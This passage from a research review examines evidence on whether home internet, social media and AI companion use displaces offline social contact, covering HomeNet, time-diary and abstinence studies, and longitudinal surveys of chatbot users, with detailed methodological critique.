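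The second panel partly tests whether inexperience caused the early harm. Someone who first went online in 1998 was inexperienced but used the newer internet. If inexperience had caused the harm, beginners in 1998 should have been harmed too. Kiesler and colleagues argue that the panel's results resemble the original families' later results, and that a changed internet is therefore a more likely explanation than differences between the samples.

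I would be wrong to treat that as settled, because the resemblance is loose.

The original families mostly showed no overall effect, while the new panel showed gains. The original sample had more teenagers, minority households and computer novices, and its internet use was measured from server records, whereas the new panel reported its own use. The panel's averages combine beginners with more experienced users, so they don't show how beginners fared.

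Neither study can separate the effect of friends coming online from the effect of better services. To do that, the researchers would have needed to ask participants in each questionnaire how many of their friends were online, then compare people who had the same services but different numbers of friends online.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *The Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* describes HomeNetToo, a 16-month study of 117 low-income adults who received free computers and internet access. They averaged 43 minutes a day online but sent only about three emails a week, probably because few of their friends and relatives were connected. The researchers found no effect on well-being or social involvement, although these participants should have been at risk if having few friends online made internet use harmful. With 117 people, though, the margin of error is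 about plus or minus .18, so the study could have missed an association as large as HomeNet's original .15 for loneliness.

In the national panel that began in 2000, heavier overall internet use still predicted an increase in depression over the year, even though far more people were online by then. This fits poorly with the idea that the internet simply became more hospitable. The panel's contrast between friends and strangers does support the narrower idea that it matters whom people can reach online.

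The original result may also have been partly chance. Its associations were small, and estimates that attract attention because they are striking often shrink when researchers repeat the study. The significant differences between the two periods do not rule this out, because an early fluke would also make the later estimates differ more from the early ones. A temporary confounder could also widen the difference. If teenagers leaving for college accounted for part of the early association, that part would have faded once they had settled in, even if internet use had caused no harm. The team would have needed a second sample of families who went online in 1995 to tell a fluke from a real but temporary effect.

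## What have later tests of social displacement found?

Most later studies have found that internet and social media use reduces offline contact little, if at all. Some have found gains, and a few have found losses. The results depend heavily on study design, and one team got opposite results from the same data.

### One dataset, two answers

Shklovski, Kraut and Rainie's *The Internet and Social Participation* (2004) reported opposite results. People who communicated online with a partner also met that partner more, but visits declined with greater internet use over time.

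Both results can be true. Suppose Ana emails a friend four times a week and visits her six times a month, while Ben emails his friend once a week and visits twice a month. A year later, Ana sends eight emails a week and visits five times a month, and Ben hasn't changed. In both years, Ana emails and visits more than Ben does because she is closer to her friend than he is to his. Only comparing the two years shows that Ana's visits fell as her emails rose.

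The comparison over time is better evidence, but it doesn't show that email caused the fall. Ana's friend may have moved across the country, which would lead to more emails and fewer visits even if email displaced nothing.

Studies that compare people at a single point in time also disagree. Nie, Hillygus and Erbring (2008), in *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability*, used time diaries and found that internet use at home was strongly associated with less time with friends and family. Use at work was associated with less time with colleagues, but had little effect on time with friends and family. By contrast, *Social interaction and the Internet* cites work from 2000 by Robinson and colleagues, who concluded that internet users had more telephone and face-to-face contact with friends and family than non-users.

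Part of the diary result may simply reflect how time is counted, because an hour spent alone at a computer, like an hour spent ironing alone, cannot also be an hour with the family. The computer displaces family time only if the person would otherwise have spent that hour with the family.

The sociologist Jonathan Gershuny (2002), in *Web-use and Net-nerds*, objected to an earlier survey by Nie and Erbring. He argued that people cannot accurately estimate how many hours they spend on an activity, and that differences between users and non-users may have existed before the users went online. For his own study, he drew a random sample of UK households and asked the same adults to keep a seven-day diary in up to three annual rounds between 1999 and 2001.

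The table gives average minutes a day for web users and non-users, before any comparison over time.

| Activity | Non-users | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting friends or having them round | 54 | 46 |
| Social life and going out, with travel | 49 | 58 |
| Television, radio and video | 163 | 135 |
| Paid work and full-time education, with travel | 220 | 255 |
| Email and browsing | 0 | 24 |

Web users and non-users spent almost the same total time on the activities in the two social rows, 104 and 103 minutes a day. Users spent eight minutes less on visits but nine minutes more going out, so the first row alone could give the impression that the web displaced social time. Users also worked or studied longer, which could explain some of the other differences.

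When Gershuny followed the same people from one survey round to the next, the apparent loss of sociability disappeared. People who started using the web spent more time than before on leisure outside the home, such as going to the cinema and eating out.

This is fairly good evidence against a large effect, though it has gaps. The diaries did not record who people were with, so dinner at home with a friend would look the same as dinner alone. Only 57% of the sample answered the first questionnaire, and about 62% of those completed a diary, so the results cover roughly a third of the people Gershuny set out to study. He checked whether busy people were less likely to keep diaries and found only small differences, but he could check this only among people who had answered the questionnaire. Also, an activity that took up 24 minutes a day could not have displaced very much.

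*The Internet and Social Interaction* (Shklovski, Kiesler and Kraut, 2006) combines a meta-analysis of studies from 1995 to 2003 with a critique of them. A meta-analysis averages results across studies, which works well if each study estimates the same quantity with some random error. One-time surveys and panels don't meet this condition, because differences between people who choose to use the internet and those who don't bias the surveys more. Averaging ten such surveys with two panels would give a precise number that mostly reflected the surveys' bias, so the two designs need separate averages.

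### Families and households that got connected

HomeNetToo, the study of low-income adults who received free computers, recorded internet use automatically, as HomeNet had. *The Social Impact of Internet Use*, by Jackson, von Eye and Biocca, compared four measures of that use with ten of social involvement and six of well-being, and the result was null for every combination.

According to *The Impact of Internet use*, participants' average number of close friends rose between the nine-month survey and the end of the study, and they spent somewhat more time with family than before they got internet access. But heavier users did not end up with more or fewer close friends than lighter users, so the internet may have had nothing to do with the rise. Similar levels of use don't explain this lack of association, since a quarter of the participants were online for more than two hours a day, while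 22% had stopped using the internet by the end.

The models have two weaknesses. The model for close friends controlled for age, race and extraversion but does not appear to control for the number of friends each person had at the start, as HomeNet's regressions would have. The model for depression controlled for daily hassles, but HomeNet had found that heavier internet use predicted more hassles. If hassles are one way internet use makes people depressed, controlling for them hides part of the effect.

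Studies of broadband reached similar or more positive conclusions. *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (2018) found that fast internet did not change how often people met friends or talked with neighbours. The paper notes that the result for friends may combine opposing effects, with some people using the internet to arrange more meetings and others staying in. *The ecology of social interactions in online and offline environments* (2016) reports that Bauernschuster and colleagues, using a large German panel, found that people with broadband at home went to the theatre and opera more often, among other activities. People usually go to such events with others, but attendance is only indirect evidence of how often they see their friends.

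### Over three years, and within a day

Researchers had a new reason to test displacement because so many people had adopted social media and used it so often. Hall, Kearney and Xing ran two tests on very different time scales.

The longer test used 2,774 members of Generation X from a national probability sample in the United States. It examined whether social media adoption in 2009 was associated with how often people had direct contact with others in 2009, 2010 and 2011. Adopters had less contact in 2011, as displacement would predict. But adoption had no association with contact in 2009 or 2010, and people whose social media use grew between 2009 and 2011 tended to have better well-being.

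For the shorter test, 116 students and other adults answered questionnaires five times a day for five days, a method called experience sampling. The researchers counted only passive use, such as scrolling, and left out chat. People who had used social media earlier in the day were no less likely to interact later face to face or with people close to them. Passive use predicted lower well-being later in the day only if the person had been alone at the time.

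The researchers concluded that neither test supported displacement. They dismissed the 2011 result as probably spurious, because the sample was large and the association was missing in the earlier years. That is a reasonable guess, but the argument for it is weak. A large sample makes small associations easier to detect without making false ones more common. And if displacement works slowly, as friends gradually stop calling, we should expect a decline that appears only after two years. Settling this would take another panel of similar length.

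The experience-sampling result has the opposite limitation. If a student scrolls through Instagram at two o'clock instead of joining her flatmates for lunch, a test that relates scrolling at two to company at five can miss the lunch she lost. It tests the narrower claim that social media use makes people less likely to spend time with others later in the day.

*Where Does the Time Go?*, by Hall, Johnson and Ross, cites a German panel study whose time scale falls between these two. In that study, by Dienlin, Masur and Trepte (2017), people who communicated actively on social networking sites had more face-to-face communication six months later. This favours augmentation, although people whose social lives were already becoming more active might have communicated more both online and in person.

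### What do people do when they stop?

In the same paper, Hall, Johnson and Ross report an experiment on which activities lose time to social media. They told daily social media users that the study was about how people spend their time, then assigned them to carry on as normal or to give up Facebook, Twitter, Snapchat and Instagram for one, two, three or four weeks. Every evening for 28 days, participants divided 16 waking hours among 19 activity categories. The researchers used study accounts to follow participants on all four platforms and check whether they were still posting.

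The final analysis covers 135 people and 3,026 diary days. Participants spent an average of 72 minutes on social media on days when they used it. The table shows how they spent that time when they abstained, in minutes per day.

| Activity | Using social media | Abstaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 99 | 133 | +34 |
| Looking after children or other family members | 33 | 52 | +19 |
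| Cooking and cleaning | 36 | 47 | +11 |
| Browsing the internet | 24 | 33 | +9 |
| Sleeping during the 16 hours | 38 | 47 | +9 |
| Driving and commuting | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Socialising at work or school | 29 | 22 | −7 |
| Socialising with close friends and family | 113 | 108 | −5 (not significant) |

Social media use seems to have mainly replaced work, childcare, chores and other browsing. Abstainers did not spend more time with close friends and family, and they socialised slightly less with colleagues and classmates. Among the 69 people who spent part of the study on social media and part off it, the only remaining differences were that they worked and browsed more while abstaining.

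Some of the published figures are unreliable. The averages add up to about 1,050 minutes a day, though participants had only 960 to allocate, and include more than 100 minutes a day at church. The paper also shows television falling from 85 minutes to 55 but gives the difference as a rise of 3. The 55 should probably be 88, since that would make the totals for the two conditions match.

The experiment is also weaker evidence against displacement than it first appears. If people had spread their 72 free minutes across all other activities in proportion to the time they already spent on them, time with close friends and family would have risen by only eight or nine minutes a day. The measured change was −5 minutes, with a margin of error of about ±8 minutes if every diary day is treated as independent. The real margin is wider, because one person's days resemble each other. If it were twice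 as wide, the data would be compatible with a gain of ten minutes.

The researchers also removed 31 people who had been told to abstain but did not manage it for more than four days. Nobody in the group that carried on as normal could be removed for this reason, so the groups were no longer quite comparable. If people who relied on social media to arrange their social lives found it hardest to give up, the experiment lost some of its most relevant participants.

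Participants' impressions differed from their diaries. In optional comments about staying connected, about two-thirds described communicating more with others while off social media. One wrote that she had to "actually go out and interact with people". The rest felt less in touch, often because they could no longer see what their friends were doing. The diaries recorded no overall increase in socialising, although they did not separate texting and calling from meeting in person.

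Social media competes with housework more than with friends, probably because people spend little of their time on it talking to anyone. University of Kansas' *Scholar shows we understand social media does not equal social interaction* (2016) describes research by Hall in which chatting and commenting made up 3.5% of time on social media. When he contacted people at random moments of the day, 98% of the social interactions they reported had taken place outside social media. Hall and colleagues draw on a principle called functional similarity, which holds that a new medium mostly displaces activities that serve the same purpose, as television did when it took audiences from the cinema in the 1950s. If people mostly use social media to pass the time or avoid a dull task, it should compete with other ways of doing that.

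However, Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the activities people turn to when they abstain are probably not the ones they originally gave up. Someone who cut back on television when she joined Facebook in 2008 might work more when she quits Facebook in 2017, because by then she checks it mostly at her desk. Consistent with this, television was the only home activity that lost time overall as people went online in the HomeNet team's 1998–99 panel, yet Hall's abstainers did not watch significantly more of it.

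### How thin is the evidence for displacement?

In their 2022 review, Hall and Liu concluded that there was little direct evidence that social media displaces face-to-face time. The University of Kansas' *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says* (2022) describes one of their arguments, which uses national surveys from the United States, Britain and Australia between 1995 and 2021. Face-to-face time fell at a similar rate in all three countries, and the decline began well before social media became popular.

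Hall suggested that time for social media came from television, work and chores. He argued that face-to-face time competes mainly with work and commuting. But when people stopped commuting during the pandemic, they spent the time working instead of socialising.

The national trends show that social media did not start the decline, but they are poor evidence that it has not contributed since. If longer working hours drove the fall in the 1990s and then levelled off, social media could have caused the later decline without any visible change in the trend. National averages also cannot show whether the people who took up social media were the ones who saw less of their friends. The trends therefore do not justify Hall's statement that the best evidence suggests displacement is "just not so", though his individual-level studies give it some support.

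Zhao and colleagues, introducing their 2026 trial of giving up AI, cite two more recent experiments by Allcott and colleagues (2020 and 2026) as evidence that people who abstain from social media can do more offline social activities and feel better. This conflicts with the 28-day experiment, but perhaps not by much, since that experiment could have missed an increase of several minutes a day in offline socializing. The two sets of results are compatible if time on social media mostly replaces work, chores and other media, and replaces a small amount of time with friends.

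Some people could still lose a lot of time even if the average loss is small. An average of five minutes a day might mean that everybody loses five minutes, or that one person in twelve loses an hour and the rest lose nothing.

### Friends or strangers?

Most of the studies so far measure people's total time online. Kraut's group came to think that this hid the most important difference, which was whom people talked to.

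The national panel they began in late 2000 recorded how often people used the internet for each of several purposes. *Effects of Internet Use and Social Resources on Changes in Depression* (Kraut, Boneva and colleagues, 2008) reports that using it for information, entertainment or escape had no impact on changes in depression. Only communication was associated with these changes, and the associations were opposite for friends and strangers, as already described.

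Opposite effects like these can make total hours misleading. If people divide their online conversation between friends and strangers, then

average effect of an hour = (share with friends × effect with friends) + (share with strangers × effect with strangers)

Two studies could record identical hours online and reach different conclusions, even if the internet affected everyone in the same way, because their participants spent those hours with different people. Suppose an hour online with friends lowers a depression score by 0.10 and an hour with strangers raises it by 0.15. The average effect of an hour online is then zero in a sample that spends 60% of the time with friends, and +0.05 in a sample that spends 40% with friends. This could explain part of why HomeNet's early effects faded, if participants spent more of their time online with friends as those friends got connected.

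The panel data cannot show why talking to strangers was associated with more depression. Kraut and Burke suggest that these conversations may displace closer friends or may be less satisfying. The finding is about depression, so it is only a guess that people lost time with friends.

*Different types of Internet use, depression, and social anxiety* (2009), a Dutch study that followed 307 adolescents for a year, suggests that the purpose of use also matters most for some people. Among those who thought their friendships were of low quality, instant messaging predicted less depression, while surfing predicted more depression and social anxiety. The messaging result is evidence for social compensation. It contrasts with the 1998–99 panel, in which extraverts gained most, though that panel compared people by personality and total use.

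Burke and Kraut then studied Facebook, where they could use server logs instead of asking people whom they talked to. Kraut and Burke describe the method:

1. 1,927 users completed three surveys, one month apart, about their social support and well-being.
2. They rated how close they felt to up to eight Facebook friends, some of whom they had picked as close friends and some of whom the researchers had drawn at random.
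3. The researchers used those ratings to train a statistical model that estimated how close each user was to the rest of their Facebook friends.
4. Server logs supplied counts of messages, comments, "likes" and posts read, without their content.

People who received more personal messages and comments from close friends reported improvements in social support, loneliness, depression and stress. Messages from weaker ties, reading other people's posts and broadcasting one's own were not associated with these improvements. Written comments had a stronger association than "likes". Receiving about 60 more comments from close friends, an increase of one standard deviation, predicted a rise in perceived support about as large as the one that follows a death in the family, when friends and relatives offer help.

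The logs avoid errors of memory, and the users' initial well-being did not predict how much their close friends wrote to them. The researchers also controlled for major life events, such as losing a job. Smaller events could still confound the result. For example, someone who spends a week at the seaside with old friends will probably feel less lonely and get many comments from them on the photographs, even if the comments have no effect on loneliness.

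Burke and Kraut (2016) concluded that the internet's effect on well-being "depends on how you use it". The evidence for this claim is stronger for well-being than for offline ties. The national panel, the Dutch study and the Facebook study separated kinds of use but measured how people felt. Most of the studies that measured contact with others, including Gershuny's diaries and Hall's abstinence experiment, counted total use. The German panel that linked active communication to more face-to-face contact is an exception. A person whose mood improves because an old friend writes every day may still be seeing fewer people, and the Facebook study would have recorded only the improved mood.

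## How does an AI companion differ from a home internet connection?

A home internet connection was a channel to other people, for example through email, whereas an AI companion is itself the partner in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues, whose team includes HomeNet's Robert Kraut, make the same distinction, noting that a companion can take up someone's social attention without another human taking part.

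This affects what we can infer about AI companions from HomeNet, because the usual explanation for why its effects faded is that participants' friends and relatives came online.

### Would harm from companions fade too?

An hour online could do more for someone's friendships once their friends had email too, but an hour with an AI companion doesn't become more useful to those friendships when friends install the same app.

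Strangers on the internet could also become offline ties. Kraut, Scherlis and colleagues (1996), in *HomeNet*, mention a girl in the study who had never dated until she started dating a boy she met through a chat service. A chatbot might encourage her to meet someone, but it cannot become an offline tie itself.

So if companions reduce offline contact, there is less reason to expect the effect to fade on its own. It still might, because people lose interest. The share of the first HomeNet participants who logged in at least weekly fell from about three-quarters at the start to about half by week 22. Of the 439 people who completed Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The effect could also fade if developers redesigned companions to encourage contact with other people.

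The effect could grow as more people use companions. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone gives a companion the attention that used to go to a friend, the friend loses company too. If the friend then downloads a companion app, both may become harder to meet. This is speculative, since the researchers surveyed users but not their friends.

### How a companion could add to human contact

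The best evidence for a benefit comes from using AI to practise conversations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used an AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Dunn thinks the preparation mainly helped them work out how to begin.

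Some of the users interviewed for Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* also rehearsed for conversations, such as one with a supervisor at work, without researchers asking them to. But Dunn's participants already had somebody to talk to. A migrant who knows nobody nearby has to meet people first, and Dunn's experiment doesn't show that a chatbot helps with that.

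Help with language and customs could matter more to newcomers. Xiao and Calvo (2026), in *AI as Relational Translator*, propose that AI should support relationships between people instead of simulating one. Their main case is first-generation East Asian migrants in Western countries. Their system would treat "I'm fine" as a phrase that might hide distress, show both sides of a family conflict, and suggest ways to raise a subject with someone from another culture. The proposal is still conceptual. Xiao and Calvo warn that users might feel better because the system's tone is warm, even if its cultural advice does nothing, so they want to compare it with a supportive chatbot that offers no such advice.

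They would count the system as successful if people came to rely on it less and saw others more, so total use would be a misleading measure. Suppose one newcomer spends 30 hours in her first month rehearsing introductions with the app, then joins a choir, deletes the app and makes many new contacts over the year. Another uses it for 30 hours a month all year, 360 hours in total, and meets nobody. A regression on total hours would suggest displacement, even if the app had helped the first woman and made no difference to the second.

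### How a companion could reduce human contact

The simplest way a companion could reduce offline contact is by taking up time, as with the internet. It could also reduce contact by relieving loneliness. Someone who feels lonely on a Friday evening has a reason to ring a friend, and may not bother if a chatbot has already cheered her up. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace better food. Relief could also increase contact, since someone who has calmed down after a bad day may be more willing to go out. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to know what people did in the hours and days after they felt better.

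Companions may also raise people's expectations of each other and so make human relationships harder to sustain, as *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues. Talayeh Aledavood, a lecturer at Aalto University, similarly says that companions raise "the perceived cost of human relationships" and that people eventually stop reaching out.

The evidence for this is limited. Aledavood's team analysed public Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 users of Replika, a companion app, and interviewed 18 people. Posts can show changes in what people write about, but they don't reliably measure how much effort people think a friendship takes. The interviewees had often turned to companions during grief or a relationship breakdown, when other people may already have seemed to take a lot of effort.

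These mechanisms would probably work at different speeds. Lost time would show up the same evening, and lost motivation over the next few days. Changed expectations might take months to affect how often a user sees friends, and could persist after the user deletes the app.

A chatbot's advice could strengthen a migrant's offline ties or displace them. In *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), users said that chatbots had given them better advice than they might have got from family or friends. A newcomer who asks a chatbot how to answer a neighbour's invitation may end up having dinner with the neighbour. If she asks it how to register with a doctor, she may not need to ask the neighbour for help.

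### Which parts of the HomeNet design still work?

| HomeNet element | Verdict for companion AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire before first access | Transfers with changes | Many people have already used a chatbot, so the baseline should come before they first use one for company |
| Automatic logging | Transfers with changes | Logs are still better than memory, but they must cover several apps and cannot show purpose by themselves |
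| A single measure of hours | Fails | It combines uses that could have opposite effects on contact |
| Recruiting whole households | Transfers with changes | Other people can confirm a loss of contact, but a newcomer's important ties may be outside the home |
| 12 to 24 months between questionnaires | Fails as the only interval | People start, stop and switch apps in between, and the products change |
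| Lagged-outcome regression | Transfers with changes | It is a useful first analysis, but lonely people are more likely to choose companions, so it has more selection to remove |

#### A baseline before companionship

A chatbot study that began before its participants had access, as HomeNet did, would struggle to find people to enroll. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about a third of US adults used them in 2024, though Pew has since changed the question. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of US adults in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The polls evidently count use differently, but both show rapid growth.

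Young people who have never used a chatbot are especially scarce. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), 61% of Americans aged 18 to 29 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. A sample of people who have never tried one would therefore be older than most users, and would include many who had deliberately stayed away. (Figures for migrants, or for other countries, could be quite different.)

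Researchers could instead recruit people who have not yet used a chatbot for company. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of US adult internet users have significant social or emotional interactions with these systems, which leaves nearly three-quarters who don't.

HomeNet's results show why it matters to start measuring early. If the study had begun with the May 1997 questionnaire, the researchers would have found no association between internet use and later loneliness and missed the earlier rise in loneliness. Zhang and colleagues recruited people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, about half of them for more than a year, so any change in their first weeks of use came before the first survey.

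It is also harder to say when companionship begins than when a modem arrives. HomeNet participants expected computers to be useful for schoolwork and household chores, but chatting soon became their main use of the internet. Zhang and colleagues found a similar shift among chatbot users. People who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers controlled for whether companionship had been their main purpose at the start. Someone might open ChatGPT in March to write job applications and first tell it about her homesickness in June. Researchers would have to ask about purpose repeatedly to notice the change.

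#### Several apps and several purposes

HomeNet's server logs covered nearly everything participants did online at home, but chatbot users are harder to follow. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) lists the share of adults who use each of seven chatbots, from 44% for ChatGPT to 3% for Character.ai. The shares add up to 116%. Since only about half of adults use any chatbot, the average user has more than two:

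average number of chatbots per user ≈ 116 / 50 ≈ 2.3

One company's logs would therefore miss much of many users' activity, and a user who switched to a competitor would appear to have quit. Switching may change little for the user. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, 110 companion users tried a new, generic chatbot, and by the third week their perceptions of it had moved significantly closer to their perceptions of their own companions.

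Software on a participant's phone and computer could record how long she spent in each app. But the records wouldn't show whether she spent an hour on ChatGPT filling in a tax form or talking about her father's death unless the software also captured what she wrote, which many people would refuse to allow.

HomeNet's researchers had better reasons for using a single measure of hours than researchers studying AI companions would have. In the study's first five months, the average correlation between different measures of internet use was .70, so people who sent a lot of email also tended to browse a lot. When Kiesler and colleagues added people's purposes for using the internet to the models for the 1998–99 panel, the overall effects did not change significantly.

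People differ more clearly in what they use chatbots for. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. So at least 49% had looked things up with AI without using it as a companion. We would learn little about companionship from their hours of use, and adding them to companion users' hours could hide an effect in either direction.

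#### What happens between questionnaires

A study lasting a year or more is long enough for slow effects to appear, but its questionnaires should be less than a year apart. In their second survey, a year after the first, Zhang and colleagues recorded zero engagement for anyone who had quit. Someone who talked to a companion every night for eleven months and then stopped would get the same score as someone who gave up after a week. The results were consistent when the researchers excluded people who had quit, but that doesn't show what the remaining users did during the year.

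Changing the questions between surveys can also make the answers hard to compare. The first survey asked people to choose their main purpose, and the second asked them to rate each purpose separately. The second format is better because people often have several purposes, but a difference in the answers may come from the new wording rather than a change in use.

An update can also change an AI companion's behavior overnight. Zhang and colleagues could not find out whether Character.AI had altered its models or moderation rules during their study. If researchers recruit everyone at about the same time, as in HomeNet, they cannot easily separate the effect of such a change from the effect of longer use.

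Staggered recruitment would help separate the effect of an update from the effect of prolonged use. Suppose some people start in January and others in April, and an update arrives in July. If the outcome fell for both groups in July, that would suggest the update or another event at that time caused it. If it fell for the first group in July and the second in October, that would suggest six months of use caused it. This only works if researchers record when updates happen and question people often enough to see the difference.

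#### Other people in the household

Because HomeNet recruited families, its researchers could see how people influenced each other. In 41 of the first 48 families, the heaviest user was a child, and the heaviest user's use correlated .54 with the average use of the rest of the family. A study of companions could similarly ask a user's flatmate whether the two still eat together, to check the user's memory.

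Flatmates are a poor comparison group, though. Suppose two women used to have dinner together five times a week, and now do so three times because one of them prefers to chat with an AI companion. The app has reduced contact equally for both, so comparing the user with her flatmate would show no difference.

Many newcomers also live alone or with people they hardly know, so researchers would need to reach contacts outside the home. Kiesler and colleagues' second panel is a partial model. Participants named up to five relatives or friends in the Pittsburgh area and five elsewhere, then rated how close they felt to each in every questionnaire. Asking some of those contacts the same questions would show whether they had noticed a change too.

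#### More selection for the regression to remove

In HomeNet, initial loneliness did not predict internet use, but Dunn and her colleague Dunigan Folk found that people who felt emotionally isolated went on to increase their social use of chatbots. Errors in measuring earlier loneliness therefore matter more in studies of companions. If a short questionnaire misses some of the loneliness that drew someone to a companion, the regression may attribute the effects of that loneliness to the companion.

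## What happens to AI companion users followed over months?

Researchers who have followed AI companion users for months have mostly found that heavier social use goes with feeling somewhat worse later. Changes in users' offline ties are much less clear, because researchers measured time spent with others in only one of these studies, and only once. None of the researchers assigned people to use a chatbot, so selection into use could explain some or all of each result.

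### Four questionnaires in a year

The strongest design is the four-wave survey in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn. According to Hedrih, 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia completed at least one questionnaire over 12 months, and 979 completed all four.

Each questionnaire covered the previous four months. Participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, including regular social conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. They also answered one question about how emotionally isolated they had felt from other people and completed a broader measure of their sense of social connection. In each wave, between 26% and 30% reported some social use.

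Folk and Dunn then examined whether social chatbot use predicted each measure four months later, and the reverse.

| Measure | Did it predict later chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes, people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more | Yes, people who used chatbots more went on to feel more isolated |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more | No significant change |

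Both measures therefore showed selection into use, but only one showed harm from use. Statistical significance is also little guide to how strong these associations are, because with between one and two thousand people, a correlation of about .06 can be significant.

According to the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn explains the split by saying that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so chatting with an AI is unlikely to shift it in a few months. That is plausible, but the split may not reflect a real difference. The analyses were exploratory, and having one significant and one non-significant result doesn't show that the two effects differ.

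Measurement error could also produce the split. Suppose chatbot use has no effect, and people's true loneliness stays constant and correlates .30 with use. If a single question measures loneliness with a reliability of .50, a lagged-outcome regression will produce a coefficient of about .11 for use, because use picks up some of the loneliness that the question missed. With a reliability of .90, the false coefficient shrinks to about .03. A model that compares people with their own usual level would be less affected by this error.

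Folk and Dunn handled time-varying confounders better by asking about major life events, including relocations, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. People who went through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain the association. Relocating had no clear link with connection or chatbot use, although a relocation in this sample could be a move across town.

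The study did not measure offline contact. Folk and Dunn suggest that easy, shallow conversations with AI may replace better ones with people, but both outcomes they measured were feelings. Someone could feel more isolated while seeing friends as often as before, perhaps because a chatbot's constant attention makes those friends seem distant.

### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* tests displacement more directly. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users in the United States and then surveyed 439 of them again, on average 362 days later. They measured engagement in three ways:

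- **Interaction intensity:** seven questions, on matters such as daily time spent chatting, pride in using chatbots and how sorry the person would be to lose them.
- **Companionship use:** how far people used chatbots for company, from their own ratings and from their descriptions of the relationship.
- **Self-disclosure:** three questions about how open and personal they felt they could be with chatbots.

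In the second survey only, participants also estimated how much time per day they had spent with other people in person over the past week, choosing from six answers that ranged from less than ten minutes to more than three hours. Well-being was the average of six items, three of which concern social life (loneliness, belonging and support).

Leaving out the background characteristics, the displacement model has two main equations, with everything on the left measured at the second survey:

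in-person time = *d* × engagement at the second survey + other influences

well-being = *b* × in-person time + *c* × engagement at the second survey + *e* × well-being at the first survey + other influences

The product *d* × *b* is the indirect effect, the part of the link between engagement and well-being that runs through in-person time. For interaction intensity, *d* was −.17 and *b* was .14, so the indirect effect was about −.02. It was also −.02 for companionship use and self-disclosure. All three effects were statistically significant but tiny. If the model is right, someone one standard deviation above average in engagement would score roughly 0.03 points lower on the seven-point well-being scale because they spend less time with people in person.

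According to the abstract, lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links between engagement and well-being, but the coefficients don't support this. Interaction intensity still had a direct association of −.06 with well-being after the researchers accounted for in-person time, so in-person time explains about .02 of the total .08, or between a quarter and a third. The direct association was no longer statistically significant (p = .074), which may be the basis for the abstract's claim, but narrowly missing significance doesn't show that the association is zero.

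#### Does the timing support a causal reading?

The study mostly does not show the order in which engagement, in-person time and later well-being changed, because all three measures come from the second questionnaire. The questions about daily chatting and daily company refer to the same week.

Because the researchers asked about in-person time only once, the data cannot show that anyone's contact fell. A man who has spent half an hour a day with other people for years looks the same as one who cut back from three hours to half an hour because he prefers his chatbot. The question also counts time with colleagues and classmates, so someone who switched to working from home would report much less in-person time.

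Another weakness is that the first equation accounts for well-being at the first survey only indirectly, through a correction for dropout. If unhappy people both chat more and go out less, that alone could produce a negative *d*. So although the study is longitudinal, its estimate of displacement is nearly as open to selection bias as one from a single survey.

Using engagement at the first survey to predict in-person time a year later would at least ensure that engagement was measured first. The published coefficients imply only a weak link between the two. Intensity at the first survey predicted intensity at the second with a coefficient of .42, and multiplying that by the coefficient of −.17 gives about −.07.

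Zhang and colleagues simulated how much people might have used chatbots between the two surveys by taking a weighted mixture of their two answers and adding random noise. The association between use and well-being was negative in every simulation, but it was strongest when the second survey had more weight. That could mean that recent use matters most, but it could equally mean that people's current circumstances affect both their chatbot use and their mood. A mixture of two answers also can't reveal a job loss or a breakup halfway through the year.

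#### Who came back?

Only 37% of participants completed the second survey, largely because about 60% of the original sample had stopped using Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return.

The participants who didn't return may also have had busier social lives. Among those who did return, the people the researchers' model had rated least likely to do so spent more time with others in person. If the study lost many heavy users who were contented and sociable, heavy use would look more isolating among those who remained than it really was.

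The researchers corrected for dropout using a standard method that estimates each person's chance of returning. The estimate relies partly on how many Prolific tasks the person had completed, which strongly predicted who came back. The correction works best if that number has no separate connection to the outcome. That is doubtful for in-person time, since someone who spends much of the day filling in online surveys may well see fewer people.

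### Replika users on Reddit

The Aalto-led study of Replika users covers a longer period, with a year of posts before and a year after each user's starting date, and it has comparison groups. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, proceeded as follows:

1. They found people on a Replika forum who wrote phrases such as "my Replika", which suggested that they used the app.
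2. They set each person's starting date as the first post or comment in any Replika forum.
3. They matched these people with other Reddit users who had posted similar amounts, used similar words and expressed similar levels of distress during the year before.
4. They compared how the two groups' language changed, a method called difference-in-differences.

The final analysis included 1,984 Replika users. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the share of posts expressing each kind of distress rose among these users than in each comparison group.

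| Comparison group | Matched users | Loneliness | Depression | Suicidal thoughts |
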